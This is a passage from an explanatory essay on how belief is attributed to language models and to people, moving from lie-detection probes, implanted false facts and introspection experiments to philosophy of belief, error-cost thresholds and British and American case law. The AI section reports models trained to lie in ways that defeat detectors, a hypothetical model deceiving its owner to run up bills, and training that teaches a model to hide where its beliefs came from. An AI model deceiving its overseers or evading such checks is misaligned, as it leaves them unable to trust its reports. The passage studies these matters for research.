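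Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, detectors typically scored between 81% and 85%. On the specially trained models, an existing probe and a classifier based on output probabilities fell to about 50%, which is chance, and a new probe reached 65%. Another language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 82%, but Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. They acknowledge a circularity, because showing what a model secretly believes is itself a form of lie detection. They conclude that no current detector supports confident claims about what a model believes.

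### Four requirements for a belief

A probe that predicts truth may not have found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief representation, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | What it demands | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on settled matters that the model should know about | Compare them with simple facts left out of the probe's training |
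| Coherence | They roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, and don't depend on wording | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup", and each with its negation |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief when producing its output | Alter the state and see whether the output changes to match |

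The accuracy requirement is a version of the principle of charity. It would be a bad requirement for a model trained on falsehoods, which could have real beliefs that were nearly all wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a different standard might suit such a model. Unlike accuracy, coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

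Information stored in a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it. This is close to the representationalist's condition that a stored content must play the right role. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone who wants to stay dry in the rain and recommends an umbrella over a newspaper. Researchers then push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state.

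In this test the researchers look inside the model, but the result is still behaviour, and they could interpret it only because they assumed that the model was trying to give good advice. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model that wants to deceive as much as one that wants to inform, though the two would write different things. If someone makes the ferry's model "disbelieve" that the plating is corroded and it stops ordering repairs, it may have been trying to keep passengers safe. A model trying to run up the owner's bills might order the repairs whatever it believed about the plating. We therefore need some idea of the model's goals to say what change in its output would show that it had used the belief, just as we did when we could only watch it.

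### Changing the state to change the answer

Ying and colleagues found that different directions met different requirements. The direction shared across subjects was more uniform than those specific to one subject, but pushing Llama's activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse. Pushing them along the subject-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers. So the best candidate for a general marker of truth may be one that the model doesn't use, and the states it does use may each apply to only one subject.

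In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) started from how a model uses its beliefs. They gave models a question with a false suggestion, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York", and let them reason before answering. To measure how strongly each answer was present, they copied the activations from each step and layer into a second run of the model. There the activations replaced "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", which the model had to continue. An answer's "belief dominance" is the fraction of steps and layers for which the second run mentioned it.

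In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the true answer led the false one by 0.45 on questions without a false suggestion. The false answer led by 0.22 when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an anonymous Reddit post, and by 0.40 when it cited an encyclopedia. Directly strengthening one of the answers steered the model to it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

This is good evidence that the states guide the answers, but the states may not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds anything to be true. They also decode a single concept, Paris, and not the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. Someone denying that Paris is the capital of Italy also has Paris in mind. Their method averages over the whole response so that passing mentions count for little, which reduces this problem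 but doesn't remove it.

### Implanted beliefs

All these methods would be easier to judge if we already knew what some model believed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came close to this by trying to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were about slightly earlier events, or were plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

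They compared three methods. The first was to state the fact in the model's instructions, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The second was to directly edit the parts of the model that link one concept to another. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

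Suppose the false fact is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against it for four turns. Finally, they trained a probe on 200 unrelated true and false statements and applied it to the implanted fact.

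Direct editing did poorly throughout. Instructions worked well on practical tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Training on documents usually produced something much more like a belief, which survived both the warning and the debate. In an experiment on another model, longer reasoning before answering had almost no effect.

The training worked except on the blatantly false facts, where it failed or only partly worked. After training on the inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A dispositionalist would call this an in-between belief. The blatantly false facts also needed more varied documents. For one of them, the model's answers matched the falsehood 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% after equally long training on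 2,000.

Relying on probes alone can be misleading. The probe mostly classified the implanted facts as true, except for the blatant falsehoods, whether they came from documents or from instructions. The probe results alone would have suggested that the instructions had changed what the model believed, even though it abandoned the instructed facts under a little pressure.

Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction that would separate false implanted facts from true statements. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained new probes, testing each on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Their success does not show that the model disbelieved the false facts, because the invented documents used more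 words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have been responding to that.

Slocum and colleagues know what they trained the model on, but even they have to test the model to find out whether it believed what it was trained on.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever fact appears between two markers in its instructions. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts the model had never seen in training, 9% of responses showed belief before training, 65% after training on documents about 100 facts, and 86% after training on documents about 10,000. The trained model gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained on a single fact did. Sutradhar and Roger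 also translated the model's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model was given a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare for a false fact as for a true one.

The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing its instructions, and the measured belief rate rose further. They point out that training a model on a test makes the test harder to trust. Similarly, the investigator would learn less from the engineer passing his test if someone had coached her on exactly what he looks for.

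### Whether models can report their own states

Decoding would matter less if a model could say accurately what was going on inside it. An accurate report isn't enough to show that it can, because a model can correctly say that it is a neural network just by repeating its training data. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore requires, among other things, that the report would have been different if the internal state had been different.

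The researchers tested this by changing the model's internal state. To find a pattern of activations for capital letters, for example, they recorded a model's activations on text written in capitals and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. They then added this pattern while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied at once that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released Anthropic models they tested reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

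In another experiment, the researchers put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model said it was an accident. When they also injected the pattern for bread into its earlier activations, the model said it had meant to use the word. The people who defended faces they had not chosen relied on the photograph in front of them, whereas the model seems to have relied on a record of its earlier state, which the researchers had altered.

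Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, confirmed that models can detect injected concepts at moderate rates with no false alarms, and found that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Open-source models can also notice that something is wrong without identifying it, and their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete things such as apples. This looks more like detecting a general disturbance than reading their own thoughts. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that their models could often predict, well above chance, which of two answers was dominant internally.

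The Claude models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may do better. But noticing a thought about bread is much simpler than reporting a belief that a hull is sound. The Anthropic researchers warn that models may invent everything they say beyond detecting the thought, such as that it felt "overly intense". Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made up their explanations in much the same way.

### From readings to beliefs

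In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for looking inside. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place within a set time. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the words typed so far, and types the next line. It could discuss the ferry like an experienced engineer. Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, because any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers who chose them.

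If he is right, conversation alone can't establish that something has beliefs, and opening the machine would reveal something that talking to it couldn't. But nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and even if very few of them make sense, the list would be far too long to store. A language model must therefore produce most of its conversation in a way that needs less storage. It could still have memorised answers to particular questions, which is why tests such as the smart oven matter.

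Looking inside a real model doesn't reveal anything as easy to recognise as Block's list. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) says that a full account would describe a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the hull is sound or wanting the owner to be pleased, and ideally keep a running log of them. Existing tools fall well short of this. A probe can test only for propositions that someone has chosen in advance. Methods that don't need a list of concepts in advance may find "hull" and "corrosion", but they don't show whether the model believes that the hull is corroded, fears it or is merely considering it. To decide between these, a researcher has to ask which attitude would best explain how those concepts affect what the model does next.

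A probe reading is therefore one more thing to explain, alongside the model's answers and actions. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that his model is lying about the hull, and Cooney and colleagues' new probe classes its answer as a lie. If the probe flags 65% of lies and 35% of honest answers, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 17%. This assumes the probe works as well on his model as on the models they tested. The model might be honest, and the probe might have failed because the question required several steps of reasoning or because the probe had learned to detect expected answers. The owner can test these explanations by rewording the question, altering the activations and checking whether the model has ordered any plating.

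## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The harbour authority cannot wait for the investigator to eliminate every rival explanation of the engineer's conduct. The ferry is due to sail in the morning, and prosecutors want to know whether to charge her with fraud. On whether she believed that the ferry was seaworthy, he can return one of four verdicts:

- She believed it.
- She did not believe it, either because she thought it was false or because she had no settled opinion.
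- She was in between, with some of the dispositions of a believer but not others.
- The evidence cannot determine whether she believed it.

"In between" describes the engineer, while "cannot be determined" describes the investigator's evidence about her. To tell which applies, he can imagine learning everything she would say, do and feel in any situation. If he could then answer yes or no, he only lacks evidence. If neither answer would be right even then, she is an in-between case.

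### Affirming equality and acting otherwise

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She argues sincerely and forcefully that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. Insightful comments surprise her more when they come from black students than from white students, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than she would for a white applicant. She may know this about herself and be trying to change.

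Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes in equality or that she doesn't. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except just after a print job. He might call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, and unstable if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, "yes, she believes it" is a good answer for someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, and "no" is a good one for a black student wondering whether to take her class. A careful general description would list what she is disposed to do without saying whether she believes in equality.

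Saying that her belief changes with the situation leaves it unclear what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. It also doesn't account for her doing both things at once, as when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. A middling credence doesn't describe her either, since she has no doubts when she considers the question.

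### Conflicting beliefs or an "alief"

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that someone like Juliet has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one, stored in separate fragments. The egalitarian belief guides what she says and consciously plans, while the racist one guides quick behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone. On their view, we hesitate over such cases because the description of the case doesn't tell us what the person has stored or which mental processes can reach it. Schwitzgebel had already objected to a similar view, arguing that saying she believes both propositions only adds confusion. The early visual system stores representations that nobody would call beliefs, so a stored representation must also be well integrated with the rest of the mind to count as a belief, and neither of Juliet's is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that saying she has both beliefs is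 worthwhile because it conveys something true about what she has stored and how her mind is organised.

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) proposes that some of our reactions come from a state more primitive than belief, which she calls alief. An alief links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, and our surroundings can trigger it directly. One of her examples is a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors who tremble on it believe that it will hold, or they would not have stepped onto it, but they have an alief along the lines of "long way down, not safe, get off". In an experiment by Paul Rozin, people watched someone pour sugar into two bottles and then chose which to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". They were still reluctant to eat from the one they had labelled as poison.

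Gendler identifies what these people believe by what they would say if asked, how they would bet and what they would infer. In later work she applied the idea to race, so that Juliet would have egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. This case is less convincing than the walkway case. The visitors would bet on the glass, but Juliet might well bet on a white student to come top in the exam. Grading and hiring also involve deliberate judgement, not just automatic reactions. And Schwitzgebel points out that automatic reactions often respond to evidence. When he learned that "LOL" stood for "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", his spontaneous reactions to it changed. Many liberals, however, would be slow to give up their stated view of race even if good evidence against it appeared.

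These cases may have different explanations. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, suggest that someone who can recall an old friend's name only when prompted has trouble retrieving a stored belief, and that a man who feels sure of a higher power in church but not in a debate has conflicting beliefs. They think people like Juliet have a conscious belief that conflicts with information available only to unconscious processes.

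Suppose a colleague shows Juliet an analysis proving that she has been marking black students too low. Mandelbaum (2014) argues in *Attitude, Inference, Association* that reasoning can change a belief, whereas an association changes only when experience changes, for instance when two things stop occurring together. If Juliet's snap judgements improve as soon as she understands the analysis, that favours a stored racist belief, and if they improve only after years of teaching brilliant black students, that favours an alief. The test isn't decisive, because reading the analysis might create new associations. Byrd (2019) examines in *What We Can (And Can’t) Infer About Implicit Bias From Debiasing Experiments* how far such results can support these conclusions.

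Schwitzgebel would say "in between" if we already knew Juliet's dispositions. For him, neither result would show what she had really believed all along, because the experiment only tells us how her dispositions change. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say "cannot be determined" until someone does the experiments, because even a complete list of her dispositions might leave open what she has stored. Gendler could say "believes" once she knew how Juliet would answer, bet and infer, if all three agreed.

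### How probable a belief has to be

The harbour authority has to act whichever theory is right. Let *p* be the probability that an attribution, such as "she thought the ferry was unseaworthy", is true. Let *F* be the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *M* the cost of failing to act on it if it is true. Taking the cost of a correct decision as zero, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*F* and the expected cost of not acting is *pM*. Acting is better when

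(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that cancelling the sailing needlessly would cost £20,000. If the engineer did think the ferry unseaworthy, letting it sail would cost £980,000 on average, because of the chance of a disaster. The authority should then cancel if *p* is above 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 980,000), or 2%. Convicting her of fraud needs a much higher probability. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

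The investigator calculated the probability that she lied in two ways and got about 4% and 25%. Either figure is high enough to cancel the sailing but far too low to convict her, so the authority can consistently cancel the sailing without convicting her.

The formula compares only two options, and finding out more is often better than either. At a probability of 25%, cancelling has an expected cost of 0.75 × £20,000, or £15,000, so it would be worth paying up to that much to learn for certain what she thought. This gives a rough answer to Walton's question about whether to keep investigating. The authority could also send a diver to look at the hull, since it wants to know her opinion mainly as evidence of the hull's condition.

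The formula also works only if the attribution is either true or false. When someone is in between believing something and not believing it, we can usually ask instead about whatever matters to the decision. A student choosing courses needs to know whether Juliet will mark her work fairly, and can decide without knowing what Juliet believes about race.

### How courts infer what someone believed

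Judges have long treated states of mind as facts they can infer from circumstances. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a Court of Appeal case, a man had lent money to a company whose directors said in a circular that they would use it to improve the buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the supply of fish, when they wanted it to pay pressing debts. Their lawyers argued that they had only stated an intention. Lord Justice Bowen replied that what someone intends is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though he admitted that such facts are very hard to prove.

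The judges relied on what the directors said under cross-examination and on what they must have known. All of them had attended the meeting that adopted the circular, when the company owed £5,000 to its bankers and £5,000 to another creditor. It would also have to repay a £21,500 mortgage at once if it missed its instalments. Lord Justice Cotton drew one conclusion in the directors' favour, that they must have expected the company to do well, because they had lent it their own money. We have been treating the engineer's refusal to board as the same kind of evidence, because she gave something up by refusing. But the directors' optimism was no defence, since they could expect the company to succeed and still misstate why it was borrowing.

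Lord Justice Fry concluded that the directors knew their statement was false, while Bowen would say only that their recklessness was great enough to count in law as fraud. Either state of mind was enough for the verdict. The House of Lords confirmed in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it or doesn't care whether it is true. An honest belief is a defence even if it is unreasonable. So in a civil claim of this kind, the investigator would not have to decide whether the engineer lied or merely accepted, for the purposes of her report, that the ferry was seaworthy. Similarly, under England's Fraud Act 2006, a prosecutor must prove that she was dishonest and knew her statement was, or might be, untrue or misleading. Adding the chance that she was undecided raises the investigator's 25% only to about 32%.

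A civil court in England decides on the balance of probabilities, which amounts to a threshold of 50% and makes sense if the two possible errors are about equally bad. A criminal jury must be sure. Courts do not put a number on "sure", and there is good reason not to treat a calculated probability above 91% as automatically enough to convict. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is 50.1%, but it seems wrong to hold him liable on that basis alone. Similarly, even if 95% of the engineers whom ferry owners pay were liars, a court should not convict this engineer without evidence about her own conduct.

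Perjury is defined partly by what the witness believes. Under England's Perjury Act 1911, a witness commits perjury by wilfully making a material statement on oath that she knows to be false or does not believe to be true. An engineer who swore that the ferry was seaworthy without having made up her mind would therefore meet the belief requirement. American federal law also depends on whether the witness believes her statement, but it does not cover paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a film producer was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction, reasoning that the questioner is responsible for noticing an evasive answer and pressing for a better one.

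A court deciding whether Juliet committed perjury by testifying that all races are equally intelligent would presumably ask what she sincerely judged to be true when she spoke. That question has a clear answer, even if she is, in Schwitzgebel's sense, in between believing and not believing what she said.

### Tests of religious sincerity

In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), prosecutors accused the leaders of the "I Am" movement of mail fraud, partly for claiming they could cure incurable diseases. The trial judge told the jurors not to consider whether the religious claims were true, only whether the defendants honestly believed them. The Supreme Court agreed that jurors may not decide whether religious doctrines are true.

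Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that jurors cannot judge whether people believe something without considering how believable it is. His logic was right, since the oddness of a claim, such as having had breakfast with a ghost, is normally a reason to suspect that the speaker is joking or lying. But how likely a person is to hold a belief depends on how believable it is to her, given her upbringing and the people around her, and jurors who find a doctrine absurd may badly underestimate how believable it is to her. They can still look at conduct, such as whether a faith healer takes her own sick child to a doctor.

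*United States v. Seeger* (1965) concerned men who refused military service but lacked the conventional belief in God that the law seemed to require for exemption. The Supreme Court interpreted the law to cover any sincere and meaningful belief that has a place in its holder's life parallel to that of God in a traditional believer's. Officials could not reject a belief because they found it incomprehensible, but they still had to decide whether the man truly held it. Under the ruling, a belief counts as religious because of its role in a person's life, so officials have reason to ask what he has done because of it as well as how he would define it.

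### Converts who seek asylum

Officials who decide asylum claims face the same question with less evidence. Many applicants say they have converted from Islam to Christianity and would face persecution at home. Officials often test them by asking about doctrine and scripture. In a similar test, officials rejected a secular humanist for knowing too little about Greek philosophers. *A review of psycho-legal issues in credibility assessments of asylum claims* (Selim, Korkman and colleagues, 2022) covers 21 studies and concludes that quizzes on doctrine cannot reliably separate true claims from false ones. Sincere believers may know little doctrine, especially if they had little schooling, and impostors can study for the test. If the impostors have prepared harder than the believers, a pass counts slightly against the applicant.

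Selim and colleagues recommend letting applicants describe in their own words what their religion means to them. This is better than a quiz, though an impostor can rehearse a story too. If officials ask why someone converted, the answer is less reliable, because people report their beliefs more reliably than their reasons for holding them. A study of 124 refugees found that some had joined in church activities before they held the beliefs, often because they liked the other members. An official who interviews such a person early on may have an in-between case, but must still classify the conversion as genuine or not.

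Under the Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023), British officials should not question an applicant mainly about her religious knowledge. Her answers should not usually decide the case, although clearly wrong ones count against her. Officials must also consider her part in church life, when she converted and whether other members of the congregation think her conversion is genuine. Even a senior church member's evidence is not conclusive, and Article18's *UK courts grapple with church leaders' expertise in assessing asylum-seekers' conversion claims* describes a dispute over how much weight it deserves. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Hanson (2025) ruled out new immigration rules on how much weight tribunals should give to baptism in asylum accommodation.

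Applicants used to have to show only a reasonable likelihood that their account was true. For claims made since 28 June 2022, however, the Nationality and Borders Act requires them to prove on the balance of probabilities that their conversion is genuine. The lower standard still applies to the risk of persecution. In *Examining the Impact of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022*, which focuses on refugee women, Honkala (2025) criticises the Act for reversing well-established principles of refugee law.

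The error-cost formula supports this criticism. If refusing a genuine convert is nine times as bad as accepting an impostor, officials should accept her whenever the probability that she is genuine exceeds 10%. A threshold of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad, which is hard to believe when refusing a genuine convert may lead to her death. The government could answer that a low threshold would attract more false claims, but it would have to show that these would do enough harm to justify the higher threshold. The rules may change again. The UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, which reached the House of Lords in autumn 2026, would create a new appeals authority and includes a clause on credibility in late claims.

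Sometimes officials don't need to settle what the applicant believes. The Home Office accepts that even a feigned conversion can put an applicant in danger, for example if people at home refuse to believe that she has renounced it. Some scholars therefore want officials to concentrate on what a persecutor is likely to think. Where sincerity matters, people who have lost their faith are at a particular disadvantage. Humanists UK's *Groundbreaking research reveals UK policies give non-religious asylum seekers the ‘weakest protection’* (2026) reports a study that found that Home Office policy does not adequately cover them. The 2023 guidance extends protection to non-believers, but many of the signs of sincerity it lists, such as baptism and church attendance, have no equivalent for someone who has simply stopped believing.
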